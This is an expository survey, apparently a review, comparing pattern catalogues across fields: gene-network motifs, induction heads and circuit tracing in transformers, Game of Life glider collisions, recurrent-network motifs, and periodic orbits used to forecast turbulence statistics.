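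Counting logical rules, as Gates and Rocha did, also gives equal weight to gates that cells may rarely use. In *Plasticity of the cis-Regulatory Input Function of a Gene*, Mayo, Setty and colleagues (2006) measured the gates produced by 12 mutated versions of the DNA region that controls the lactose genes in *E. coli*. The normal version behaves like something between an AND gate and an OR gate. A few mutations could make it resemble a pure AND gate, an OR gate or a switch with a single input, but no other type appeared. This evidence supports both sides, because a gate can change so easily that nobody should infer it from the wiring, but it has a limited range that experimenters can measure and a mathematical model can describe.

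Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, defend wiring diagrams by defining function more broadly. They consider how varied a circuit's outcomes are, rather than which pattern of activity it produces. One of their measures, basin entropy, depends on how the starting states are divided among the attractors. It is zero if every starting state leads to the same attractor and one bit if half lead to each of two attractors. By such measures, the wiring of the 104 distinct three-node motifs does shape their behavior. A forecaster could use a circuit's wiring to judge how many outcomes to expect, but would still need to know the gates to predict which one will occur.

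An entry can also record what kind of node occupies each position. Qian, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Colored motifs reveal computational building blocks in the C. elegans brain*, labeled the worm's neurons as sensory neurons, motor neurons or interneurons, which lie between the other two. Earlier studies had found nothing unusual about the number of three-neuron chains. With the labels added, the chain from sensory neuron to interneuron to motor neuron, whose likely function is plain, became the most significant three-neuron pattern. However, Qian and colleagues built their null model by shuffling the labels, which also erases the tendency of some types of neuron to connect to others. The chain may therefore be significant mainly because its individual links are common.

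Each added detail also makes the catalogue longer. With three labels, the 13 three-node patterns become 273 and the 199 four-node patterns become 13,770. Qian and colleagues estimated that patterns of five neurons would number in the millions, too many to test for significance.

### Induction heads

The attention head with the best-established function is probably the induction head, which continues repeated text. Suppose a passage mentions "Dr Velasquez" and later contains "Dr" again. If each word is one token, the model can predict "Velasquez" in three steps:

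1. At the first "Velasquez", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and adds the information "the token before this one was Dr" to the residual stream there.
2. At the second "Dr", the induction head, which sits in a later layer, gives most of its attention to positions marked as following "Dr". It finds the first "Velasquez".
3. The induction head copies the identity of that token into the current position's stream, which raises the probability that the model will write "Velasquez" next.

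This procedure doesn't depend on what the words mean, so researchers can identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice and looking for heads that attend to whatever followed the current token the first time. Like a glider's description, the mechanism's description covers cases nobody has tried.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic proposed that induction heads might be the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts better. They measured this ability by comparing the model's error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th.

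Some of their evidence came from timing. Early in training, models with two or more layers abruptly improved at in-context learning, just as their induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot carry out the three steps, showed no jump. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that a single layer could build an induction head, and the jump appeared in one-layer models too. In small models, ablating the induction heads removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, they had only correlations, and they presented the claim as a hypothesis. They also found heads that passed the test with random tokens but did more than copy, such as one that attended to the matching word in a translation.

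Later experiments on larger models support part of the claim. In 2024, Crosbie and Shutova ablated the small share of heads that behaved most like induction heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. Performance on tasks that required recognizing an abstract pattern fell by up to about 32%, to near chance. On ordinary language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of seeing examples in the prompt.

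Yin and Steinhardt showed in 2025 that such results can lead researchers to credit the wrong heads. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a set of examples illustrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. Some heads score highly on measures of both types, so ablating the top induction heads can also remove function vector heads. When they separated the two groups in 12 models, they found that learning a task from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads started as induction heads and changed during training.

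The original claim was about prediction error over long texts, and the newer result is about accuracy on tasks with a few examples, so the two do not directly contradict each other. The account of how induction heads continue repeated text has held up well. The account of their role in the model's wider behavior needed revision, and Olsson and colleagues had tested that role by ablation only in small models.

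### The same head in different prompts

A head's weights are fixed, but what it does depends on the signals it receives. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced these signals one prompt at a time and found that a head can respond to different information in different prompts for the same task.

Their method, ACC++, starts from the score that determines how much attention a head at position d pays to position s. It splits the score into a sum:

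score = Σ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams entering the head at the two positions. The directions uₖ and vₖ and the strengths σₖ come from the head's weights. A term is large when the first stream points strongly along uₖ and the second along vₖ, so each pair of directions works as a separate channel. ACC++ divides the output of every earlier component among these channels and treats each piece as a candidate signal. It removes candidates one by one, starting with the most influential, until the head's attention to position s falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to attend there. Repeating the procedure for the heads that produced these signals gives a circuit for that prompt.

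Franco and colleagues applied this to indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The circuits fell into clear groups according to the form of the prompt. In GPT-2, the order of the names mattered, so a sentence beginning "Ann and Bob met" can have a different circuit from one beginning "Bob and Ann met". In Pythia, smaller changes in wording mattered more. Heads received systematically different signals in different groups, so the models had several ways of predicting the name.

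When Franco and colleagues repeated the task in four languages, the models reused many of the same heads, but the signals were often specific to one language. Circuits tended to be more similar for more closely related languages. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern on the same task, where components recurred across examples but the features that identified the name did not.

An entry that lists only a head and its usual role would hide these differences. An entry could instead describe the head's channels, which its weights determine, and list the signals that use them in each type of prompt. This could help explain how a head's role changes on out-of-distribution inputs, but the list would have to cover each new type of prompt or language separately.

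The evidence so far comes from small models, and the different signals were found mainly in one task. ACC++ identifies what makes a head attend to a position, which is only part of what determines the model's answer. Ablating some of the signals often affected performance, however. Many signals also lack a usable description. Franco and colleagues had a language model propose a description for each signal, then tested whether it fit text where the signal was strong better than it fit random text. The share of signals that passed was 63% in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models.

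## Recording how entries interact

A list of sync5's six particles is enough to work out when a beta will meet a gamma, but not what the collision will produce. Any list of parts has the same gap. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on how networks compute internally, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that after splitting a network into parts, researchers have to describe both what each part does and how the parts interact. People have worked out every interaction between two gliders in the Game of Life, so gliders are a good case for seeing what a record of interactions can do and how quickly it grows.

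### The 71 collisions of two gliders

Two gliders can collide in 71 ways, not counting rotations and reflections, and 28 of these leave nothing, according to LifeWiki's *Glider synthesis*. The *Life Lexicon* sorts the collisions by angle. Of the 38 right-angle collisions, 11 leave nothing, as do 17 of the 33 head-on ones. Some collisions produce a named unstable pattern that always develops in the same way. The last column shows what these patterns leave behind, as given in LifeWiki's *List of common evolutionary sequences*.

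| Product | Number of collisions | Final debris |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | – |
| Block | 6 | – |
| Honey farm | 5 | four beehives |
| B-heptomino | 3 | three blocks, a ship, two gliders |
| Pi-heptomino | 3 | six blocks, five blinkers, two ponds |
| Traffic light | 3 | four blinkers |
| Blinker | 3 | – |
| Glider | 2 | – |
| Pond | 2 | – |
| Loaf and blinker | 2 | – |
| 14 other products | 1 each | various |

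The messiest collision takes 530 ticks to settle and leaves four gliders, eight blinkers, four blocks, a beehive and a ship.

The list is finite because gliders on distant lanes miss each other, which leaves only a few pairs of lanes to check, and each pair of lanes in a head-on collision has only eight distinct timings. Delaying one glider by eight ticks puts it two cells further back along its diagonal. Four ticks later, each glider has moved one cell, and the pair is back in its original arrangement, one cell further along.

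Within those eight timings, a single tick can change everything. Here the upper glider is heading down and to the right, and the lower one up and to the left:

```
. # . . . .
. . # . . .
# # # . . .
. . . . . .
. . . . . .
. . . # # #
. . . # . .
. . . . # .
```

After eight ticks, only a block remains. The next table shows what happens if the lower glider is running late on the same path.

| Delay of the lower glider | What remains |
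|---|---|
| none | one block |
| 1 tick | four beehives |
| 2 ticks | eight blinkers and four beehives, after almost 400 ticks |
| 3, 4 or 5 ticks | nothing |
| 6 ticks | as for 2 ticks |
| 7 ticks | as for 1 tick |
| 8 ticks | one block |

Someone who recorded the lanes but not the timing could still give probabilities. If all eight delays were equally likely, the gliders would leave nothing with probability 3/8 and a block with probability 1/8. These probabilities would not apply to gliders from a gun, because they arrive on a fixed schedule.

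A small sideways shift in a glider's path can matter just as much. LifeWiki's *Collisions of a glider with common objects* lists 12 outcomes for a glider that hits a blinker. On three neighboring lanes, the results are a block, a reaction that runs for 2,602 ticks, and a spark that vanishes after 17 ticks.

### Building objects from the table

People also use the collision table in reverse, to choose gliders that will produce a particular object. LifeWiki's *Tutorials/Glider syntheses* describes one way to do this:

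1. Find a random soup in Catagolue that happens to produce the object.
2. Go back about 20 ticks and isolate the patterns that reacted to form it.
3. Delete any that turn out to be unnecessary.
4. Look up a collision that makes each remaining pattern, and arrange the gliders so that everything arrives on time.

The tutorial applies this to a still pattern that appeared at tick 919 of one soup. Its ingredients were a pi-heptomino, a block, a boat and a blinker. Two gliders can make each of these, so eight gliders build the whole pattern. An older recipe used 12, and the smallest known recipe uses five.

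Builders usually make larger objects in several stages. They make a simpler object first, let it settle, and then send more gliders to convert it. The next glider can arrive at any time if its target never changes, but timing matters if the target oscillates. For example, a beacon repeats every two ticks, and a common step that adds a boat to its end works for only half of the glider's possible timings.

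By December 2025, builders had glider recipes for every still pattern of up to 23 cells, including more than 1.6 million patterns with exactly 23. But in 2022, Ilkka Törmä and Ville Salo demonstrated a still pattern of 306 cells that no set of gliders can produce, and others have since found such a pattern with only 154.

*Synthesis Of Complex Life Objects From Gliders* (2003) reports that the more common an object is in random soups, the fewer gliders it takes to build, with a few exceptions. The pentadecathlon is rare in soups but needs only three gliders, and nobody found that recipe until 1997.

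### Three gliders and more

With a third glider, the number of possible collisions becomes infinite. LifeWiki's *3-glider collision* explains that some pairs of gliders emit a new glider, which can travel any distance before the third one hits it. In late 2017, a member of the Life community compiled a database of 464,746 three-glider collisions, more than 6,500 times the number of two-glider collisions. The database leaves out some cases and contains some duplicates.

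In the forum thread *Enumerating Three-Glider Collisions*, the contributor dvgrn proposed listing these collisions by taking each of the 71 two-glider collisions and adding a third glider from every direction, on every lane and with every delay that lets it touch the reaction. Each case's label then gives the original collision and the third glider's direction, lane and delay.

It can be hard to tell whether the third glider interacted at all. Comparing the final debris with and without it can miss an interaction, because a glider can pass close to a reaction, change only a spark that dies anyway, and continue unharmed. dvgrn argues that this should still count as an interaction, because the altered spark could matter if a fourth glider hit it. A finding that two things don't interact may therefore hold only while nothing else is present.

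What people look for also affects the record. Nobody noticed a three-glider recipe for a clean switch engine, a moving pattern that many larger devices use, until 2017. dvgrn suspects that earlier searches had produced it and discarded it as another messy explosion.

A complete table of two-glider collisions gives little idea of what more gliders can do. biggieblog's *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains that fifteen gliders are enough to build anything that gliders can build. Every construction starts from the same few gliders, and only their spacing determines what they make. One part of the machinery approaches from far away while signals bounce between it and the rest. Each round trip takes half as long as the last and gives one binary digit of the building instructions, depending on whether the distance needs rounding down. Roughly the first 1.2 million digits only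 build a better device for reading the others, so the starting distance is on the order of 2^1,200,000 cells.

### Where addition breaks down in a transformer

Every attention head and MLP neuron in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream is always a sum of contributions. The components' effects don't generally add up in the same way, because later layers do more than take weighted sums of the stream. Researchers therefore need interaction rules as well as separate measurements of each component.

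Three parts of the design prevent this. A neuron responds only when its input is large enough, so two weak signals can activate it together when neither could alone. An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so attending more to one position means attending less to others. A normalization step before each layer rescales the whole stream, so the effective size of each contribution depends on all the others.

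Features that share neurons also interact, even if their meanings are unrelated. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied how small networks fit more features into a layer than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features as directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring the activity along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A threshold at zero removes the two negative values, which leaves the correct reading. When the first two features are both active with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. The arrangement works well if the features rarely occur together, but someone who tested them one at a time would not see this error.

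### Backup heads and joint effects

Researchers usually test whether a component matters by ablating it, but other components can change what they do when it is missing. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 Small picks the right name in indirect object identification. Three heads appeared to be mainly responsible for copying the correct name to the output. Ablating all three reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by only about 5%. Other heads, which normally contributed little, copied the name instead.

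McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between layers of a 7-billion-parameter model in *The Hydra Effect*. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network and would be an obvious reason for it to develop backups. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied a lot between prompts. Some of it came from normalization, because removing a head's output can make the stream smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges what remains.

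A small example shows how two components can look useless separately and still be essential together. Suppose two heads each add 2 units of a "plural subject" signal, and later neurons pass this signal on up to a ceiling of 2. (Two neurons can do this if one copies the signal and the other subtracts anything above 2.) The model's score for "are" exceeds its score for "is" by

lead = 2 × min(signal, 2) − 2

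If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "are" is 1 / (1 + e^(−lead)).

| Heads left working | Signal | Lead | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| first only | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| second only | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| neither | 0 | −2 | 12% |

Ablating either head alone does not lower performance, but ablating both lowers it by 76 percentage points. A library based on single ablations would therefore list both heads as irrelevant to agreement.

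Adding the separate effects can also overestimate the combined effect. If the later neurons pass on only the part of the signal above 2, both heads are necessary, so ablating either one causes a loss of 76 points, and so does ablating both. Adding the separate effects would give a loss of 152 points, which is impossible.

Testing pairs would reveal both situations, but there are many pairs to test. The models that Li and Subramani studied had up to 1,188 components, which make about 705,000 pairs, and up to 350,208 neurons, which make about 61 billion. In Life, distance rules out most pairs because objects far apart can't affect each other quickly. The residual stream has no similar limit, since any component can influence every later layer. Testing pairs would also miss a function with three copies, because ablating two leaves one working.

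### How an attribution graph works

Rather than ablate every combination, researchers can trace which components influenced each other on a particular input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from a prompt to the model's next token, in six stages:

1. **Train a replacement for the MLP blocks.** The researchers use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one. Putting these features in place of the MLP blocks gives the replacement model.
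2. **Fit the replacement to one prompt.** They run the original model on the prompt and record where each attention head attends and how strongly each normalization step rescales the stream. They hold both fixed at those values.
3. **Add the errors.** The features do not reproduce the MLP blocks exactly. The difference at each layer and position becomes an error node, which makes the output match the original model's on this prompt.
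4. **List the nodes.** Besides the errors, these are the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each position and the most likely next tokens.
5. **Calculate the edges.** With attention and normalization fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight connecting them.
6. **Prune and group.** They remove nodes with little influence on the output, then combine features with related meanings into supernodes.

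Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and connects to a "Texas" feature with a weight of 0.5, so the edge has a value of 2. If a "state" feature contributes 0.6 and an error node 0.4, the total input to "Texas" is 3, and two-thirds of it comes from "Dallas". An error node has no explanation and no incoming edges, so a graph that depends heavily on error nodes leaves much of the computation unexplained.

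Each graph holds for only one prompt. If "Dallas" in the prompt is changed to "Oakland", the heads may attend differently, other features may cross their thresholds, and the errors will change. The graph also takes the attention pattern as given, so it can't show why a head attended where it did. Researchers therefore test hypotheses drawn from a graph by changing features in the original model.

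Before being fitted to a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for an 18-layer model matched the original's next token about half the time. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Because the weights between features do not depend on the prompt, Ameisen and colleagues considered listing them as general interaction rules. They found that many large weights connect features that are almost never active together. Such weights have little effect in practice and are probably a result of features sharing space. Filtering them out requires statistics on which features occur together. Like the reaction probabilities of sync5, these statistics come from a particular set of inputs and may not hold for others.

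### Annotating graphs automatically

Grouping features by hand can take one to two hours per graph, which limits how many graphs a person can study. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this work to GPT-5 mini. The model wrote a description of each feature from five passages that activated it, then sorted the descriptions into named groups. Processing a small graph cost about five cents.

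They tested it on 100 prompts that require an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In 97 cases, the groups for Gemma 2 2B included one for the intermediate state or country. Strengthening that group made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing it made the answer less likely. However, GPT-5 mini grouped the features using their descriptions, the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens, without using the graph's edges. On arithmetic problems, the labels were too coarse to show structure that other researchers had found.

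Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use fixed rules instead. They measure each feature on several related prompts and classify it by which words activate it and how consistently. For example, a feature that is active on "is" before different answers probably helps produce an answer rather than representing the word "is". For the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups.

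To test the groups, the researchers suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for highly influential features chosen without regard to meaning. The method was less reliable for other subjects, and worked for only 18.9% of pairs in a test about painters.

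These success rates are based on the best result from seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups, with the strength of the change tuned for each pair. Changing all three groups was best in only 15% of cases. The best combination depended mainly on the target state, so knowing what each group represents was not enough to predict which groups to change together.

Automation makes it possible to search many graphs for recurring patterns, but neither study did so. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a second model look for interesting ones. They reviewed ten and found two worth reporting. In one, features for rivers were active after "the highway begins to follow the North", before the model had mentioned water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests it had planned ahead.

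That search was for unusual graphs, but a catalogue needs common ones. To find them, researchers would have to count how often the same groups connect in the same way and compare the counts with a null model, as biologists did for gene networks. Palit and colleagues took a step in this direction by finding shared cores, but these cover only four concepts and record which features recur, not how they connect.

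### Motifs that recombine in recurrent networks

The clearest example of neural network motifs that combine in new ways comes from much smaller networks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible Multitask Computation in Recurrent Networks Utilizes Shared Dynamical Motifs*, trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at every step, so it is a dynamical system in the same sense as the Game of Life. The tasks involved responding to a direction immediately or after a delay, reversing it, or comparing it with another. A constant input specified the task.

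The researchers looked for fixed points, which are states where the network would remain if its input stayed the same. The arrangement of fixed points shapes the activity around them. A few arrangements, which the researchers called dynamical motifs, recurred across tasks. One was a ring of fixed points in which each position corresponded to a direction. When a stimulus moves the network's activity to a point on the ring, the activity stays near that point after the stimulus ends, so the ring works as a memory. The network used the same ring for different tasks that required remembering a direction. Other motifs rotated the activity or separated it into two choices.

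In these networks, motifs mostly combine in sequence. A task has phases, such as seeing a stimulus, waiting and responding, and the input determines which motif the network uses in each. Each phase starts from the activity at the end of the previous one. For instance, two tasks with a delay can use the same memory motif even if one requires an ordinary response and the other a reversed one.

When the networks' units could have only positive activity, different clusters of units carried out different motifs. Ablating a cluster damaged the tasks that used its motif and left the others mostly intact. Someone who knew which motifs a task used could therefore predict which ablations would harm it. The transformer components that Li and Subramani studied were not specialized in this way.

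The networks could also reuse motifs for new tasks. After training a network on some of the tasks, Driscoll and colleagues kept its internal connections fixed and trained only the input that signaled a new task. The network learned the new task quickly if it had already learned the necessary motifs from earlier ones. This is good evidence that the motifs are real building blocks, although the tasks were designed to share parts. Text does not divide so neatly into phases, and it is unclear whether large language models reuse motifs in the same way.

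Later work has looked for similar reuse in brains. In *Building Compositional Tasks with Shared Neural Subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in monkeys that switched between three related tasks. The tasks shared patterns of neural activity for what the animals saw and how they responded, but the relevant patterns were linked differently in each task.

Separately trained networks may also develop different motifs. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Huang, Singh and colleagues compared about 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four tasks. More complex tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights more different. For such tasks, a catalogue of dynamics would apply to a new network better than a catalogue of connections.

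## Weighting the entries to forecast a chaotic flow

In the recurrent networks that Driscoll and colleagues trained, the task determined which motif came next. Turbulent fluids also have recurring patterns, but no task determines their order. Forecasting a fluid's average behavior from a catalogue of these patterns therefore requires knowing how often each one occurs. These frequencies, called weights, are hard to obtain without first observing the flow.

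### Turbulence as a path between repeating flows

In 1948 the mathematician Eberhard Hopf suggested that a turbulent flow moves through a repertoire of simpler patterns, each an exact solution of the equations of fluid motion. A point can represent the complete state of a fluid in a space with one dimension for each number needed to describe that state. The point traces a path as the fluid moves. If the motion repeats exactly, the path closes into a loop called a periodic orbit.

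An unstable periodic orbit is a loop that nearby paths tend to leave. A fluid that started exactly on the loop would stay there forever, but the slightest disturbance would grow and carry it away. In Hopf's picture, a turbulent flow passes close to one of these orbits, follows it for a while, then drifts away and approaches another. In many of the orbits researchers have found, the flow pattern repeats but is shifted sideways.

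The usual test case is Kolmogorov flow, in which a two-dimensional fluid fills a square whose opposite edges are joined. A steady force pushes the fluid left and right in alternating stripes. The Reynolds number, Re, measures the strength of this forcing relative to the fluid's viscosity. Below about Re = 10, the fluid moves smoothly in stripes. At Re = 40 it is turbulent but mostly quiet, with occasional bursts of high dissipation (the rate at which viscosity turns motion into heat). At Re = 100 it is strongly turbulent.

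### From orbits to averages

Small errors grow in this flow as they do in the weather, so researchers use the orbits to forecast statistics, as *Perturbing Chaos with Cycle Expansions* (2023) recommends for chaotic systems in general. Examples for a fluid are its average dissipation and the share of time it spends in bursts. If Γⱼ is the value of a statistic on orbit j, the forecast for the whole flow is

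Γ = w₁Γ₁ + w₂Γ₂ + … + w_NΓ_N

where N is the number of orbits and the weights w add up to 1. Each Γⱼ is easy to calculate because the orbit is a closed loop. The weights are necessary because a chaotic system visits some regions more often than others. *Comment on "Time-averaged properties of unstable periodic orbits and chaotic orbits"* (2009) used this point to answer a claim that averages over periodic orbits disagree with averages over chaotic motion. The disagreement came from counting every orbit equally.

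For some simple chaotic systems, periodic orbit theory derives the weights from the orbits themselves. Let Λ be the factor by which a small disturbance in a given direction grows or shrinks over one period. An orbit's weight is then proportional to

1 / (the product of |1 − Λ| over all directions in which disturbances grow or shrink)

Suppose disturbances grow in only one direction and almost vanish in the others. An orbit on which they triple each period gets a weight proportional to 1/2, and one on which they grow elevenfold gets a weight proportional to 1/10. The flow leaves the second orbit faster, so it spends less time near it.

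The theory needs a complete list of orbits up to a given length, as *Computing Chaotic Time-Averages from Few Periodic or Non-Periodic Orbits* (2023) explains. It also makes mathematical assumptions that the equations of fluid motion do not satisfy.

### A catalogue that was too small

Chandler and Kerswell (2012), in *Simple invariant solutions embedded in 2D Kolmogorov turbulence*, tried the approach at four Reynolds numbers. They simulated the flow in runs of 100,000 time units and looked for moments when it nearly returned to an earlier state. (The shortest orbit they found at Re = 40 takes 2.83 units.) They then applied Newton's method, which tackles a difficult equation by repeatedly solving linear approximations to it. This can turn a near-repetition into an exact one if the starting guess is good enough.

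At Re = 40, Chandler and Kerswell found 50 recurrent flows, including a few steady or steadily drifting patterns. Each state in their simulation consisted of more than 22,000 numbers, but disturbances to these recurrent flows grew in at most nine independent directions. They compared two weightings based on instability with a control that weighted every flow equally. The amplitude of the average velocity profile was 0.232 in the simulation, compared with 0.214 and 0.215 using the instability-based weights and 0.219 using equal weights. The choice of weighting mattered little because most of the flows resembled each other and were good predictors individually. All three weightings missed the rare states with high energy or dissipation.

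The catalogue was inadequate at higher forcing. At Re = 60, equal weighting was again the best of the three, but it gave an amplitude of 0.200, compared with 0.228 in the simulation. At Re = 100, the nine periodic orbits that Chandler and Kerswell found covered too little of the range of dissipation to produce a usable distribution. Their search could find an orbit only if the flow followed it for a full period, which becomes less likely as orbits become more unstable. They estimated that their simulations were perhaps a hundred times too short for Re = 60 and above.

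### Finding orbits and counting visits

Page, Norgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent flow patterns as a basis for two-dimensional turbulence*, removed the need to wait for a near-repetition. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take a random snapshot of the turbulent flow and guess a period T and a sideways shift. Simulate the flow for time T, apply the shift, and calculate a recurrence loss, which is the size of the difference between the final and starting states divided by the size of the starting state. The simulator can also calculate how the loss responds to every number in the starting state. Gradient descent uses this information to adjust the state, period and shift until the loss is about 0.015 or less.
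2. Use Newton's method to turn the result into an exact orbit.
3. Run a long simulation and label each snapshot with the nearest orbit. To measure distance, a neural network first compresses each snapshot to 128 numbers at Re = 40 or 512 at Re = 100.
4. Count how often a snapshot with one label follows a snapshot with another, and convert the counts into transition probabilities.
5. Calculate the stationary distribution, which is the set of shares that stays the same when the transition probabilities are applied once more. These shares are the weights.

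The first step can also target particular kinds of orbit. To find bursts, Page and colleagues added a heavy penalty to the loss whenever the average dissipation was below a chosen level.

A catalogue of three orbits is enough to show how the last two steps work. Suppose orbit A is quiet, B is intermediate and C is a burst, and someone counts 1,000 transitions between labelled snapshots:

| Nearest orbit now | A next | B next | C next | Total |
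|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540 | 60 | 0 | 600 |
| B | 60 | 210 | 30 | 300 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 70 | 100 |

From B, for example, the flow moves to A with probability 0.2, stays with probability 0.7 and moves to C with probability 0.1. The stationary distribution is 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The share near B is unchanged after one more step, since 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3.

If the average dissipation is 0.08 on A, 0.12 on B and 0.25 on C, the forecast for the whole flow is

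0.6 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.109

Equal weights would give 0.15. If C spends half its period above a dissipation of 0.2 and the other orbits never reach that level, the flow should be above it 5% of the time.

If the search had missed C, the snapshots near it would probably have been labelled B, and the weights would have become 0.6 and 0.4. The forecast for average dissipation would have fallen only from 0.109 to 0.096, but the forecast for the share of time spent above 0.2 would have fallen from 5% to zero. Missing a rare entry can therefore change the forecast of an average only slightly but make a forecast of extremes badly wrong.

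### Results at two Reynolds numbers

At Re = 40, earlier researchers had found about 50 orbits, all with low average dissipation. Page and colleagues found 38 with periods below 8 time units, a range in which only four had been known. Many of the new orbits were bursts. At Re = 100, they found 151 orbits, up from nine previously known.

| | Re = 40 | Re = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of labelled run (time units) | 25,000 | 10,000 |
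| Length of reference run (time units) | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Error in size of velocity fluctuations | 1–2% | about 10% |
| States missing from the reconstruction | lowest dissipation | high dissipation and high energy |

The weighted orbits at Re = 40 reproduced nearly the whole distribution of dissipation, including the rare bursts that earlier attempts had missed. The transition probabilities showed that the flow usually enters a burst through about three "gateway" orbits. At Re = 100, the weighted orbits gave an almost perfect average velocity profile, but their distributions had gaps at the high end, much as in the example without orbit C.

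Even at Re = 40, a library of orbits that matches the statistics well may still cover some parts of the flow poorly. *Characterizing the Reynolds number dependence of the chaotic attractor in two-dimensional turbulence* (2025) sorted states of the flow by similarity and found two clusters of bursts. Only one orbit in the library visited the smaller cluster.

### Whether the result is a prediction

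The weights came from a simulation of the same flow at the same Reynolds number, although the paper's subtitle is *Predicting statistics from structures*. In the three-orbit example, they are the row totals divided by 1,000. The same holds for any long labelled run, apart from a tiny discrepancy caused by its first and last snapshots. The transition probabilities show the order in which the flow visits the orbits, but calculating the weights amounts to measuring how much time the flow spends near each one.

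As with the particle models of cellular automata, anyone who has run the simulation could measure the averages directly, without a catalogue.

The result still tests Hopf's picture, because Page and colleagues did not adjust the weights to match any of the statistics they reported, and a single set of weights worked for dissipation, energy and velocity. If the orbits had described the flow poorly, knowing how often it came nearest to each one would not have been enough to reproduce these statistics. The reference runs were also 10 and 25 times longer than the labelled ones. But a forecast in the stronger sense would need weights from another source, or weights that still work when conditions change.

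### Weights from the orbits themselves

Redfern, Lazer and Lucas (2024), in *Dynamically relevant recurrent flows obtained via a nonlinear recurrence function*, found that a simple rule based on instability works well at Re = 40. They improved the older search by measuring similarity by the interactions between waves in the flow. A simulation of 60,000 time units yielded 101 orbits, 14 of them with high average dissipation.

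Their rule makes each weight inversely proportional to the sum of the orbit's growth rates, so an orbit twice as unstable gets half the weight. They compared it with equal weights and with weights fitted by computer to the true distribution of one quantity. The table gives the mean squared error for three distributions.

| Weights | Dissipation | Energy input | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
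| Inverse instability | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Fitted to dissipation | 0.0012 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Fitted to energy | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.00053 |

The fitted weights predict the quantity used to fit them almost perfectly, but this advantage largely disappears for other quantities. Weights fitted to dissipation predict energy less accurately than the instability rule does, even though the rule uses no information about how often the flow visits each orbit.

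Chandler and Kerswell had tried the same rule and found it no better than equal weights, probably because their catalogue contained few bursts. A catalogue's diversity also seems to matter more than its size, since Redfern and colleagues reproduced the energy distribution with only 20 well-chosen orbits.

However, Redfern and colleagues recommended this rule after comparing several on the same flow, so it needs to be tested on a different flow. The full formulas of periodic orbit theory did worse in that comparison and severely underestimated the extreme events.

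Wang, Ayats and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematically established chaos and forecast of statistics with recurrent patterns*, obtained a distribution from orbits without fitting any weights. They studied Taylor-Couette flow, the motion of a fluid between two rotating cylinders, in a small section of the gap and under conditions where the flow is only weakly chaotic. Each time the flow passed a chosen checkpoint in its cycle, they recorded the torque on the cylinders. Each recorded torque, together with a simple rule about which branch of a curve the flow was on, almost completely determined the next.

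This reduced the problem to a one-dimensional map, a rule that turns one number into the next. One can list all the periodic orbits of such a map up to any length. Wang and colleagues found a matching fluid orbit for every one that passes the checkpoint up to eight times per period. The orbits appeared in the same order as those of the tent map, a textbook example whose distribution is known exactly. The team could then transfer that distribution to the fluid by matching the two sets of orbits. For example, if the tent map spends 4% of its time between two neighboring points, the fluid's torque should be between the two corresponding values on 4% of passes through the checkpoint.

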